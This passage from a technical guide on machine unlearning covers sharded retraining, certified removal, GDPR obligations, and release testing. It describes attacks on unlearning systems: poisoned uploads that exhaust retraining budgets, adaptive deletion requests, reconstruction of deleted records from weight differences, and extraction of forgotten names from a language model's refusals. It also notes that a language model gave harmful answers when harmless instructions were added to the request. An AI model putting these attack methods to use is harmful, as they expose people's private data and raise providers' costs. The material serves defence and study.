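A provider that already retrains every week can leave out deleted records at almost no extra cost. Li and colleagues dismiss periodic retraining as too slow and costly for real services, which is a fair objection for the largest models.

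Full retraining also limits the loss of accuracy when the deleted records are especially valuable. Cianfarani and Cohen trained an image classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, deleted 9,000 of them and retrained from scratch. Accuracy fell from about 88% to 83.2% when they chose the pictures at random, and to 81.6% when they started with the pictures they estimated to be most valuable. However, retraining doesn't protect the privacy of people whose records remain. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some tasks an attacker with very few records can use deletion requests to reconstruct almost the whole dataset, even if the provider retrains perfectly.

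### Retraining one shard from a saved copy

The photo service's shards and votes follow a design called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. "Isolated" means that the submodels exchange no information during training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, also divide each shard into slices, so that a deletion needn't restart a submodel from the beginning:

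1. The provider adds the slices to a submodel's training one at a time, and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
2. To delete a record, it loads the copy saved before that record's slice and trains onward from there without the record.

Suppose a shard of 250,000 photos is divided into five slices of 50,000. The provider trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on up to all five, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of work. If the deleted photo is in the fourth slice, the provider repeats only the fourth and fifth stages, which take nine units. Averaged over all five slices, a deletion takes 11 units, a saving of 27%. Adding slices can raise the saving to at most a third, but it requires more saved copies of the model, and 20 shards with five slices each already need about 100.

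With 20 shards and 50 slices, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a shopping dataset 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number pictures 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. The method did much worse on ImageNet. It handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19 points because each submodel had too few examples of each class. Starting from a model already trained on public pictures reduced such losses, and kept the drop in top-five accuracy below one point in a test with CIFAR-100 and ten shards.

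### How many shards a batch touches

If the provider handles deletions one at a time, each one costs one submodel retraining, whichever shard it falls in. Batching changes this, because two deletions from the same shard need only one retraining. With 20 shards, a random deletion misses a given shard with probability 0.95, and 20 random deletions all miss it with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

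20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

An attacker who knows which shard holds each record can request one deletion from every shard and force the provider to retrain all 20 submodels. The table gives the number of submodel retrainings for deletion batches of different sizes.

| Deletions | One at a time | One batch, random shards | One batch, attacker picks the shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 12.8 | 20 |
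| 60 | 60 | 19.1 | 20 |
| 2,300 | 2,300 | 20 | 20 |

Keeping the assignment random and secret saves about a third of the work at 20 deletions and almost nothing at 60. Batching matters far more, since it limits the work of an update to one full retraining however many requests arrive. Bourtoule and colleagues found that SISA's advantage over batched full retraining disappears once a batch holds more than about three deletions per shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous requests to several shards as a weakness of SISA.

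For the photo service, three deletions per shard is 60 in total, and that many arrive in less than five hours. A weekly batch has about 2,300 deletions and affects every shard, usually including its first slice. The service would therefore have to do a full retraining every week, so sharding doesn't reduce the work of routine deletions. It is still useful when one photo must be removed quickly, such as an intimate picture uploaded without consent.

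A smaller service can save more by keeping each contributor's data in one shard. If someone deletes 100 photos that the provider scattered at random, the deletions will touch 19.9 of the 20 shards on average, compared with one if the photos were all in the same shard. The provider should still choose that shard at random and apply its upload limits to linked accounts.

### Requests that depend on earlier models

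Users often decide what to delete because of what they saw the model do, but many proofs about unlearning assume that they decide without looking at it. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) calls deletion requests that are influenced by the model adaptive, and shows that they break SISA's guarantee.

The paper's example uses a model that only memorises, with two copies each of 900 different records split across three shards. A submodel gives the right label for a record in its shard and otherwise answers "don't know". If the two copies are in different shards, the right label wins by two votes to one. If they are in the same shard, "don't know" wins. Random assignment separates the copies about two-thirds of the time, so the service gets about 600 of the 900 records right.

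An attacker now deletes those 600. SISA correctly removes them from the submodels, but the other 300 stay where they were and the service gets all of them wrong. If the provider had retrained from scratch with a new random assignment, the service would have got about 200 right, so anyone can tell that the provider didn't. The assignment of the remaining records to submodels still reflects which records people deleted and why.

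The researchers also attacked neural networks on three image datasets. They assumed that each training picture belonged to the submodel most confident of its correct label, then deleted the pictures they had matched to half of the submodels. Those submodels ended up less accurate than the others more often than chance would explain. This attack needs each submodel's output, so a provider that wants to keep its shard assignment secret should publish only the combined answer. Doing so reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the attack in the memorising example needed only combined answers.

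Gupta and colleagues' remedy is differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to the answers that they reveal little about the assignment. The protection wears out as the service answers queries, and the provider has to retrain in full after roughly

ε² / (8ε′² ln(1/δ))

answers, where ε is the total amount the answers may reveal, ε′ is the amount for one answer, and δ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. With ε at 0.5, ε′ at 0.001 and δ at one in a million, that is about 2,260 answers. The noise would also be overwhelming. With one standard way of adding it, a tag with all 20 votes would be only 1% more likely to win than a tag with none. The researchers admit that their theory gives no useful guarantee in most realistic settings. Adding much less noise during training did stop their own attack, at a modest cost in accuracy, but that is evidence about one attack.

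A provider that has to retrain every shard anyway can more simply shuffle the records into new shards each time and start from fresh random weights. The update is then an ordinary full retraining. The photo service could do this every week for little more than it already spends.

### Adjusting weights within an error budget

Gradient ascent moves the weights in roughly the right direction but by an arbitrary distance. A Newton step also uses the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. Suppose the delivery-time model has fully learned three parcels that each went 100 kilometres and took one, two and three days. The best value of w is the average, 2. Without the three-day parcel it would be 1.5. At w = 2 that parcel's gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, and the two other parcels each contribute 1 to the curvature, so the step gives

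w = 2 + (−1)/2 = 1.5

This is exactly what retraining would give, because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere. For most models the curvature varies, so the result differs slightly from retraining. Calculating the curvature also takes a lot of computation, since for a model with a million weights it is a table with a trillion entries. Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, reuse the calculation for one record when they delete similar ones, and report an 82-fold speed-up over the standard version. They offer no certificate for deep networks, and say that provable guarantees tend to depend on impractical assumptions.

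Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, do give a guarantee, for linear models. For any set T of possible models, they require

P(unlearned model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in T) + δ

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. With ε at 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining, apart from the small allowance δ. An observer who examines the weights therefore learns little about whether the record was ever there.

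The small error left by a Newton step could give the record away, so the provider hides it by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. That noise can hide only a limited total error. After each deletion, the provider calculates an upper limit on the new error and adds it to a running total. It has to retrain in full when the total exceeds

σε / √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

where σ is the strength of the noise. With σ at 10, ε at 1 and δ at 0.0001, the budget is 2.28. If each deletion uses 0.02, the model can absorb 114 of them.

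In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, deleting data from a classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions lowered the classifier's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. The method could remove the data's influence only from the last, linear layer. The rest of the network came from a model trained on a billion Instagram images, which the researchers treated as public data that nobody would ask to remove. A provider in Europe can't safely assume that, since people in those pictures may have deletion rights too.

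### Poisoned records that use up the budget

Some deletions use more of the budget than others. In Guo and colleagues' tests with handwritten digits, oddly shaped digits had the most influence on the model and were the hardest to remove. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) describes an attack that exploits this difference to raise the provider's computing costs. The attacker slightly alters some records before uploading them, so that deleting each one will use as much of the budget as possible. The attacker later requests their deletion one by one, and every request is for a genuine training record.

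The table shows how many deletions a model could handle before it had to retrain in full.

| Dataset | Ordinary records | Poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, all ten | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten digits, only 3 and 8 | 132 | 8.15 |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Movement data from phone sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 |

For the two-digit model, 1,000 ordinary deletions would force seven or eight full retrainings, while deleting 1,000 poisoned records would force about 109. Accuracy before the deletions was nearly identical with and without the poison, so an accuracy test before release would not have revealed the attack. The attacker didn't need the provider's data, since records prepared with similar data from elsewhere worked about as well.

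The provider can make the model less sensitive to single records by adding more noise or by strengthening regularisation, which penalises large weights. With the strongest settings tested, the two-digit model handled 512 poisoned deletions before retraining, but its accuracy without an attack fell to 92.6%, from 95.4% at the settings in the table. Marchant and colleagues also discuss screening out records with unusually large influence. Some honest records also have large influence, and these may come from people the dataset barely represents.

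No later study appears to have tested a defence against this attack. The most dependable response is probably to stop users' requests from triggering retraining. When the budget runs out, the provider can hold further deletions until its next scheduled run, if that run comes before the legal deadline. An attacker can then delay other people's deletions by some days but can't multiply the number of training runs. Removing records in large batches with Newton steps isn't a full substitute, because in Guo and colleagues' worst-case analysis, removing ten records together can use about 100 times as much of the budget as removing one, whereas removing them one at a time uses about ten times as much.

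### Certificates for neural networks

Guo and colleagues' proof doesn't cover deep networks, whose loss has many separate low points. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, describes noisy fine-tuning as the usual way round this. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a version in which the provider shrinks the weights if they exceed a set size, then trains further on the retain set only. The provider caps the size of each gradient and adds random noise at every step. Over many steps, the noise hides whatever the deleted records contributed.

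The provider sets the number of steps in advance, so poisoned records have no error budget to use up. Marchant and colleagues had already noted that methods with a fixed running time would resist their attack, although poisoned records might damage such a model in another way. The guarantee covers only deletions chosen in advance, so adaptive requests remain a problem.

Loss of accuracy is the larger obstacle. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, ran the method on a small image network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%. Another 300 steps of ordinary training didn't restore it. Noise that is tiny for each weight adds up to a large change across the network. If a model has 5 million weights and each moves by about 0.001, the combined movement has a length of about 2.2, which can be far larger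 than the capped gradient.

They also explain why it is hard for unlearning with this kind of certificate to use less compute than retraining. The certificate holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If 1,000 steps could turn the old model into a good unlearned one, then 1,000 steps from random weights would give a nearly identical result, and the provider would have a faster way to train from scratch.

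The paper's own method adds the noise to one block of weights at a time and assumes that the old model is already fairly close to the retrained one. This avoided most of the collapse, but the certificate depends on the distance between the two models. The provider has to estimate that distance, because measuring it for a given deletion would require retraining.

### Keeping a contributor's influence in one part

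A customer's data is much easier to remove when the customer's model is built as an add-on. If the provider trained the add-on only on that customer's data and never used the data for the original weights, deleting the add-on removes all of the customer's influence. Deleting it is not enough if the provider has merged the add-on into a shared model or used its outputs to train another model.

FlexOlmo, a language model design that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, extends the idea to a shared model. Each data owner trains a separate module alongside a common public model, and the provider can later remove a module without retraining the rest. This design suits a few publishers or hospitals with large collections. It would be impractical for the photo service, which would need 50,000 modules, each trained on about 100 photos.

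In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep a summary of each person's pictures in an external memory. To forget someone, the provider deletes their summary and briefly retrains the network on the retained data and one sample picture of that person. This was up to 54.8 times as fast as full retraining. But the network also learned from the deleted pictures, and the researchers say they can't guarantee complete removal. A provider that took the sample picture from the requester would also have to guard against altered uploads.

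Training on fewer records also helps limit the cost of deletion. In *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025) train a linear classifier on a selected subset of the available records and prove a guarantee against an attacker who can see only what the system stores. The guarantee is weaker than the usual one, but it may be enough for a provider that actually erases everything else.

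### What European law requires of a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to have a company erase their personal data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies, such as that they have withdrawn their consent or that the company processed the data unlawfully. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research. The article doesn't mention trained models, so its effect on them depends on whether a model contains personal data.

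The European Data Protection Board addressed that question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely to reveal the data of people in its training set, either through direct extraction or in answers to queries, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators decide this case by case. If a company developed a model with unlawfully processed data, they can order the company to erase some or all of the dataset or, if that is proportionate, the model itself. The opinion mentions unlearning as a possible response to complaints that a model has memorised someone's data, but it sets no technical standard, so a certificate with ε at 1 has no defined legal status.

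Regulators have taken different positions on whether deletion requests extend to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store no personal data, and that people can therefore demand changes to a service's inputs and outputs but not to the model's weights. Draft guidance from the UK regulator in 2020, which Gupta and colleagues quote, said that erasure might require "re-training the model...or deleting the model altogether". France's regulator, the CNIL, accepted in February 2025 that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request about a model. Where the right does apply, the CNIL said it would consider which solutions are reasonable and might allow more time.

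People disagree about whether an output filter is enough when the weights still hold the data, and about how long a provider may wait for its next training run. A provider that wants to wait should first test whether anyone can extract the person's data from the current model, and keep the results. The photo service has an easier case than the chat assistant because it returns only tags, whereas a language model may reproduce a passage word for word. If the tests extract the data, the provider shouldn't wait for a distant training run.

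### Matching the method to the service

The provider can start with the cost of one full training run and the number of deletions that will arrive between updates. The thresholds below are rough, and every row applies to a provider that unlearns only stored records and handles them in scheduled batches.

| Model | Deletions per update | Shared or customer | Method to try first | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
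| Small enough to retrain within hours | Any number | Either | Full retraining | Scan each new version for backdoors |
| Medium, with a costly full run | Fewer than about one per shard | Shared | SISA | Keep the shard assignment secret and check the accuracy of the submodels |
| Medium, with a costly full run | More than about three per shard | Shared | Full retraining with new shards | Finish each run before the legal deadline |
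| Linear layer on fixed features | Many small requests | Shared | Certified removal | Hold requests when the error budget runs out, and have a plan for deletions from the fixed part |
| Large language model | Few or many people | Shared | Delete from storage, filter the answers and leave the data out of the next training run | Test for extraction and tell people that the weights haven't changed |
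| Large language model | A few large data owners | Shared | One removable module for each owner | Design it before training and never merge the modules |
| Add-on to a large model | Any number | Customer | Delete the add-on or retrain it | Find every copy and every later model built on it |

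## Limiting what observers learn from model updates

Releasing an updated model can expose a deleted record, even if the provider deleted it correctly. Anyone who saved the old model's outputs can send the same queries to the new one and compare the results, and some of the differences will come from the deletion.

Suppose Maria asks the photo service to remove a picture of her tattoo. Her former partner has a copy, and sends it to the service before and after the update together with some other pictures of tattoos. The service returns its confidence in the tag "tattoo" (these numbers are invented):

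| Picture | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's, deleted | 0.98 | 0.71 | −0.27 |
| Similar, still in the training set | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Similar, never in the training set | 0.74 | 0.69 | −0.05 |
| Very clear, never in the training set | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

The old version's score of 0.98 is weak evidence on its own, since a clear picture from outside the training set scores 0.97. The drop of 0.27 is much harder to explain unless Maria's picture was in the training set and was later removed. Her former partner has learned through membership inference that the service trained on the picture and that somebody wanted it removed. If the model had been trained on data from patients with one disease, the same comparison could reveal a diagnosis.

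### What two versions give away

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, were the first to measure how well an attacker can detect a deleted record by comparing a model's outputs before and after the deletion. Their attacker trains stand-in models on similar data, deletes records from them, and uses the outputs from before and after to train a classifier that recognises deletions. The target models were retrained from scratch, so faulty unlearning can't explain the results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.88 against a decision tree that predicted income, while an ordinary membership attack on the old version alone scored 0.50. Comparing versions barely helped against a network for handwritten digits (0.51), so the risk depends heavily on the model.

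Membership inference requires a copy of the record. In *Learn What You Want to Unlearn*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what an attacker could learn without one. Their attacker is a company that hosts the model for its developer, so it sees the weights from before and after the model unlearns a picture. The difference between the two sets of weights approximates the deleted picture's gradient, so the attacker searches for a picture whose gradient points the same way. After approximate unlearning, this attack, called inversion, recovered pictures clear enough to show what the object was. After full retraining, it mostly failed unless the training set was tiny (4 to 16 pictures), because the randomness of training obscured the deletion's effect on the weights.

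Hu and colleagues found that customers can sometimes infer the class of deleted records, even though they can't see the model's weights. For each class, the attacker prepares ten test inputs that the old version of the model classifies with near certainty, then looks for the class whose confidence falls most in the new version. When the developer removed about five pictures from a class, the attack identified the right class in nine out of ten cases after approximate unlearning and three out of ten after retraining. When the developer removed the whole class, it succeeded in ten out of ten cases after approximate unlearning and nine out of ten after retraining.

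### Reconstructing a record from a linear model

In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) could reconstruct a deleted record almost exactly from a linear model's weights before and after that one deletion. Simple models seem safer because they have too few weights to memorise much, and the paper confirmed that membership inference on a single linear model does little better than guessing.

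A slightly larger delivery-time model shows why. It estimates days as a + bx, where x is the distance in hundreds of kilometres. Three parcels went 100, 200 and 300 kilometres and took one, two and three days. A fourth went 400 kilometres and took six days. The best fit to all four is a = −1 and b = 1.6. After the provider deletes the fourth parcel's record and retrains, it is a = 0 and b = 1.

The attacker subtracts the new weights from the old ones, which gives (−1, 0.6), and multiplies the result by a table C. For this model, C holds the number of parcels (4), the sum of their distances (10) and the sum of the squared distances (30):

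4 × (−1) + 10 × 0.6 = 2

10 × (−1) + 30 × 0.6 = 8

Dividing 8 by 2 gives 4, the deleted parcel's distance in hundreds of kilometres. In general,

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − x·β⁻) x

where β⁺ and β⁻ are the old and new weights, x is the deleted record's inputs, including a constant 1 that goes with a, and y is its outcome. The bracket on the right is a single number, so the left side is the record itself, multiplied by that number. The constant 1 reveals the multiplier. Here it is 2, and the new model predicts four days for a 400-kilometre parcel, so the deleted one took six.

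An outsider who doesn't know C can estimate it from similar public data. Bertran and colleagues did this with income records from three US states and still recovered deleted records nearly perfectly. They also recovered recognisable images from linear models trained on fixed features.

Keeping the weights secret does little to protect a simple model such as y = ax + b if the service returns exact numbers, because an observer can calculate a and b from two queries. Certified removal also doesn't stop an observer from comparing the model before and after a deletion. It only limits how much the unlearned model differs from one retrained without the deleted data.

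### Records that nobody asked to delete

An update can also expose people whose data stays in the model. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who requests a deletion to study other people's records. When they removed 5% of the training pictures from an image classifier, its scores changed less on the remaining pictures than on pictures it had never trained on. The model had memorised the remaining pictures, while its scores on unfamiliar ones depended more on what it had learned from the deleted data. A picture whose score hardly changes is therefore more likely to be in the training set.

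Fu and colleagues built an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never in the training set, using the probability that each version of the model assigns to the correct label. A high total of the two probabilities suggests that the model trained on the record at some point, and a large difference suggests that the record was deleted. In the tattoo example, Maria's picture has a total of 1.69 and a difference of 0.27, while the retained picture has 1.93 and 0.01. The very clear picture has 1.94 and 0.00, so the attack would wrongly classify it as retained.

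The table shows the percentage of retained pictures that attackers correctly identified as training data for a network trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The first two columns give results for an existing attack on one version of the network, and the third gives results for the new attack on both versions.

| Deletion method | Old version only | New version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 72.3 | 86.4 | 94.6 |
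| Sharded retraining | 70.0 | 79.3 | 88.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.1 | 82.9 | 91.4 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 83.4 instead of 86.4 for the new version after full retraining, but the pattern is the same. Fu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model fitting the remaining records more closely when it is trained without the deleted ones, which widens the gap between the remaining records and all other data.

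These percentages ignore false alarms, so an attacker who labelled every picture as training data would score 100%. The three-way test is more informative. With equal numbers from each group, the attack classified 92.5% of records correctly after full retraining, compared with 33% for guessing. But using equal groups still overstates how well the attack would work in practice. At the photo service, a weekly batch removes about 2,300 of 5 million photos, so an attacker who wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would have roughly 50,000 false alarms. That would be a problem for an attacker trying to list every deletion, but not for one who only wants to know about Maria.

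The attack depends much more on overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. On CIFAR-10, it placed 53.4% of records correctly when both versions were heavily overfitted and 37.5%, only slightly better than guessing, when neither was. It placed up to 73.7% of records correctly on a small language model that classified text, but that model was 99% accurate on its training data and 46% on new text. A provider should measure this gap before it spends money on other defences.

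### Finding forgotten names without the old model

All these attacks need both the old and new versions of the model, but the attack in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) needs only the new one. Some unlearning methods make a language model refuse questions about the forgotten person or say that it doesn't know. If the model answers similar questions about other people, the refusal shows what somebody wanted removed. For example, a medical assistant that refuses only when a question links a particular patient with HIV treatment reveals that link.

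The attacker sees only the model's text output and has a set of ordinary questions that the model was not trained to forget. The attacker turns these questions into templates, fills in different names, and concentrates on the names and templates that produce unusual refusals. Because unlearning often causes refusals about related people too, the attacker tests the most likely names equally in a final round. The attacker then puts the identified name into every template to learn which questions the provider had targeted.

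The researchers tested the attack on three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using three unlearning methods. In the main tests, each model had unlearned one person or one relationship, and the attack identified it every time.

| Test set | Candidates | Queries | Forgotten questions recovered | Recovered questions that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 71 names | 500 | 86% | 68% |
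| PISTOL | 552 ordered pairs of names | 1,000 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 223 names | 5,000 | 87% | 58% |

The TOFU search stopped as soon as one candidate was clearly ahead, which cut it to 2,488 queries out of about 804,000 possible combinations of names and questions.

Forgetting the answers thoroughly did not protect against the attack. With negative preference optimisation on PISTOL, the model's answers shared no words with the forgotten ones, yet the attack recovered 96% of the questions. A provider that tested only whether the old answers were gone would have passed this model.

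The attack used short lists of candidates, and the forgotten names had to appear among the ordinary questions. A general assistant has millions of possible names and may have forgotten thousands of them. When a model had forgotten two people, the attack still ranked both at the top but sometimes misjudged how many had been forgotten. These limits matter less when someone already suspects that a particular dentist made a request, because they can ask the model about her and a few of her colleagues.

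An output filter has the same weakness, because it also refuses. Au and colleagues suggest making forgotten subjects indistinguishable from ordinary ones, but they didn't test a way to do it. They doubt that varying the wording of refusals would be enough, since the attack detects refusals by their meaning and combines evidence from many questions. Refusing more broadly would make the assistant less useful and could still leave a visible boundary between the subjects it refuses and those it answers.

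For the dentist, the filter could give the same reply that the assistant gives about any private person it has no information on, so she would blend in with thousands of other dentists. This won't work for a celebrity, and replying "I don't know" doesn't fully hide a deletion. LUNAR, one of the tested methods, steers the model towards such replies, and the attack still recovered 78% of the forgotten questions on average.

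### Returning labels without scores

The photo service can make comparisons harder by returning only tags, without confidence scores. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a logistic regression model, this cut the attack's score from about 0.97 to 0.55, because deleting one record seldom changes the top label. Returning the confidence score for the top label alone left the attack at about 0.95, so the provider has to withhold all confidence scores. For a chat assistant, the equivalent is to stop returning the probabilities of individual words.

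Fu and colleagues found that returning only labels gave less protection. The success rate of their three-way attack on a CIFAR-10 model fell only from 62.9% to 53.3%. That model labelled all its training pictures correctly but only 68% of new ones. After retraining, deleted pictures are new to the model, so about a third of them should change from a correct label to a wrong one, which an attacker can see without scores. Hiding scores therefore works best on models that aren't badly overfitted. Chen and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to estimate the hidden scores from labels alone, a possibility they left for later work.

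Returning labels without confidence scores doesn't change the model's accuracy, but some customers need the scores. A hospital, for example, may use them to decide which scans to refer to a specialist. The provider could keep returning scores to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, and return only labels to the public.

### Batches, schedules and old versions

Batching saves computation and makes one record's effect harder to isolate. If two parcels are removed from the linear model in the same update, the calculation above gives a weighted mixture of both, and the attacker can't separate them without more information. Chen and colleagues found that deleting ten records together from a training set of 5,000 lowered their attack's score from 0.97 to 0.84. In a separate test, they replaced ten deleted records with ten new ones and the attack still scored 0.94, so adding new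 data doesn't reliably hide deletions.

By contrast, Fu and colleagues' results show that deleting records in large batches doesn't make an overfitted network safe. Their attack became more accurate as the share of deleted data rose from 0.1% to 40%, and even the smallest share was at least 50 records. Their accuracy figure combines all three groups, so it doesn't isolate the risk to deleted records. A likely reason for the difference is that an overfitted network memorises each picture separately, and loses its unusual confidence in a deleted one whatever else is deleted with it.

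Inversion also gets harder when an update covers more records, though Hu and colleagues could still show five readable reconstructions after removing 128 pictures in one approximate update. They also tried altering the new model before release, and conclude that all their defences greatly reduce accuracy. However, their results for one defence, further training on 100 extra pictures, are better than that. At one setting, the recovered images became too blurred to be useful by the researchers' own measure, while the model was 6% more accurate than the undefended one.

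A fixed release schedule prevents observers from using timing to link an update to a particular request. If the photo service updated within an hour of each request, Maria's former partner could see when she made hers, and anyone who requested a deletion would know that it caused the next change. With weekly releases, about 2,300 deletions share the same date. An attacker can weaken this protection in a quiet week by filling the batch with deletions from fake accounts, because the effects of records the attacker knows are easier to account for. The provider should therefore count the unrelated contributors in a batch, not the requests.

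Waiting for a larger batch conflicts with deleting promptly. A small service that receives 12 deletions a month would need more than four months to collect 50, well past the GDPR's usual limit of one month. It can't rely on batching, so it should withhold scores or choose a model that overfits less. Urgent cases are difficult for a large service too. If it retrains one shard immediately to remove an intimate picture, it creates the before-and-after pair that an attacker wants. It can take the picture out of public view at once and release the retrained shard later, together with the other queued deletions.

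The provider should stop serving the old version when the new one goes live. If both remain available, anyone who later obtains a copy of Maria's picture can compare the two versions' answers to it. Retiring the old version doesn't stop someone who has already saved its answers, so it protects mainly against people who become curious afterwards.

Customers often want an old version of a model to stay available after an update. A company that has tested its software against one version may need weeks to check the next, and Microsoft keeps several versions of a fine-tuned model available for deployment. But a deleted record still influences answers from the old version, so a long overlap also undermines the deletion. A short, published overlap with scores turned off in both versions is a reasonable compromise for paying customers. Copies kept for rollback don't create this problem if nobody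 outside the provider can query them.

### Differential privacy

The defences so far make particular attacks harder. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks that nobody has invented. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, give the standard definition. A training algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible models,

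P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Here, ε (epsilon) and δ work as they do in certified removal, but the comparison is between training with and without one record. The usual method caps gradients and adds noise throughout training.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a membership attack's hit rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. With ε at 0.7 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts 1% false alarms can detect at most about 2% of members. With ε at 5, the multiplier is 148, so the limit at that false-alarm rate is above 100% and no longer restricts the attack.

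In practice, noise with a large ε has stopped the attacks that researchers tried. The table shows Fu and colleagues' results after full retraining, for a small image network on CIFAR-10 and for their language model. "Attack" is the percentage of records that the attack placed in the right group, where guessing gives 33%. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which reduces overfitting but gives no privacy guarantee.

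| Defence | Image model, attack | Image model, accuracy | Language model, attack | Language model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 68.0 | 73.7 | 46.3 |
| Labels only | 53.3 | 68.0 | 66.3 | 46.3 |
| Dropout | 43.9 | 63.2 | 49.7 | 42.1 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 34.1 | 31.2 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 29.4 | 27.8 |

Differential privacy made the attacks no better than guessing, but it lowered the image model's accuracy by at least 18 points, which few photo services would accept. Fu and colleagues prefer dropout, and their results support that choice for a service without very sensitive data.

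The guarantee also weakens with every release. In the worst case, the ε values of separately trained versions add up, so a photo that stays through a year of weekly updates at ε = 0.1 has a total of 5.2. A deleted photo's total stops growing once the photo leaves the training set. The guarantee covers one record at a time, so it is much weaker for someone with 100 photos in the training set than for someone with one.

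The provider has to preserve the differential privacy guarantee when it deletes data. Gu and colleagues trained image models with differential privacy and then applied three approximate unlearning methods. The risk to deleted records fell, but the risk to some retained records rose above the promised limit, especially after the removal of the records most exposed to membership inference. The researchers estimated each record's risk from about 250 models trained with it and 250 without, so a few of the results above the limit may be due to chance. The original guarantee covers only the original training run. A provider that has promised its contributors a particular ε should retrain with the same protection after deletions, or use an unlearning method that has its own guarantee for the retained records.

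## Testing an updated model before release and undoing a bad update

Software companies usually test new code before customers get it, and keep the previous version in case the tests miss something. A provider can treat each batch of data operations the same way. The photo service applies a week's new uploads, corrected tags and 2,300 deletions to produce a candidate model. The old model keeps answering queries until the candidate passes its tests. Microsoft already checks fine-tuned models before customers can deploy them, but a shared model needs broader tests because a fault affects every user.

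### The release tests

The provider can run the tests in this order, so that real users only meet a candidate that has passed everything else:

1. Overall accuracy on a fixed test set, which catches models that an update has ruined.
2. Accuracy for each class and each group of customers, which catches damage that the overall score hides.
3. Safety behaviour, including refusals and a repeat of the backdoor scan.
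4. Protected facts, meaning questions whose answers no update should change.
5. A small share of live traffic, such as 1% of queries for a day.

The provider should collect the test items itself, since contributors who supplied them would know what the tests cover.

Safety tests should send harmful requests both alone and with ordinary instructions added. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. After preference tuning, the version with 7 billion weights gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time when a harmful request came with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit, but rarely did so without one. A test that sends only the bare request would miss this fault, even though users often add word limits.

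For a chat assistant, the protected facts should cover subjects where unlearning a name might damage the model's knowledge, but comparing answers can miss damage to its reasoning.

### What a test set can detect

Suppose the photo service tests its model on 5,000 photos and gets 90% right. The standard error, which measures how much a score would vary by chance with a different sample of photos, is

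√(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0042, or about 0.4 points

Bicycles make up 1% of the test set, or 50 photos. An update cuts accuracy on them from 90% to 40%, so the model now gets 20 right instead of 45. Those 25 extra mistakes lower the overall score by only 0.5 points, which is barely more than the standard error. On the bicycle photos alone, accuracy falls by 50 points and the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

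Testing both versions on the same photos removes some of the uncertainty, but retraining also changes some answers at random. If the new model loses 150 correct answers and gains 125, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √275, or 17, so the overall net loss of 25 still wouldn't justify blocking the release.

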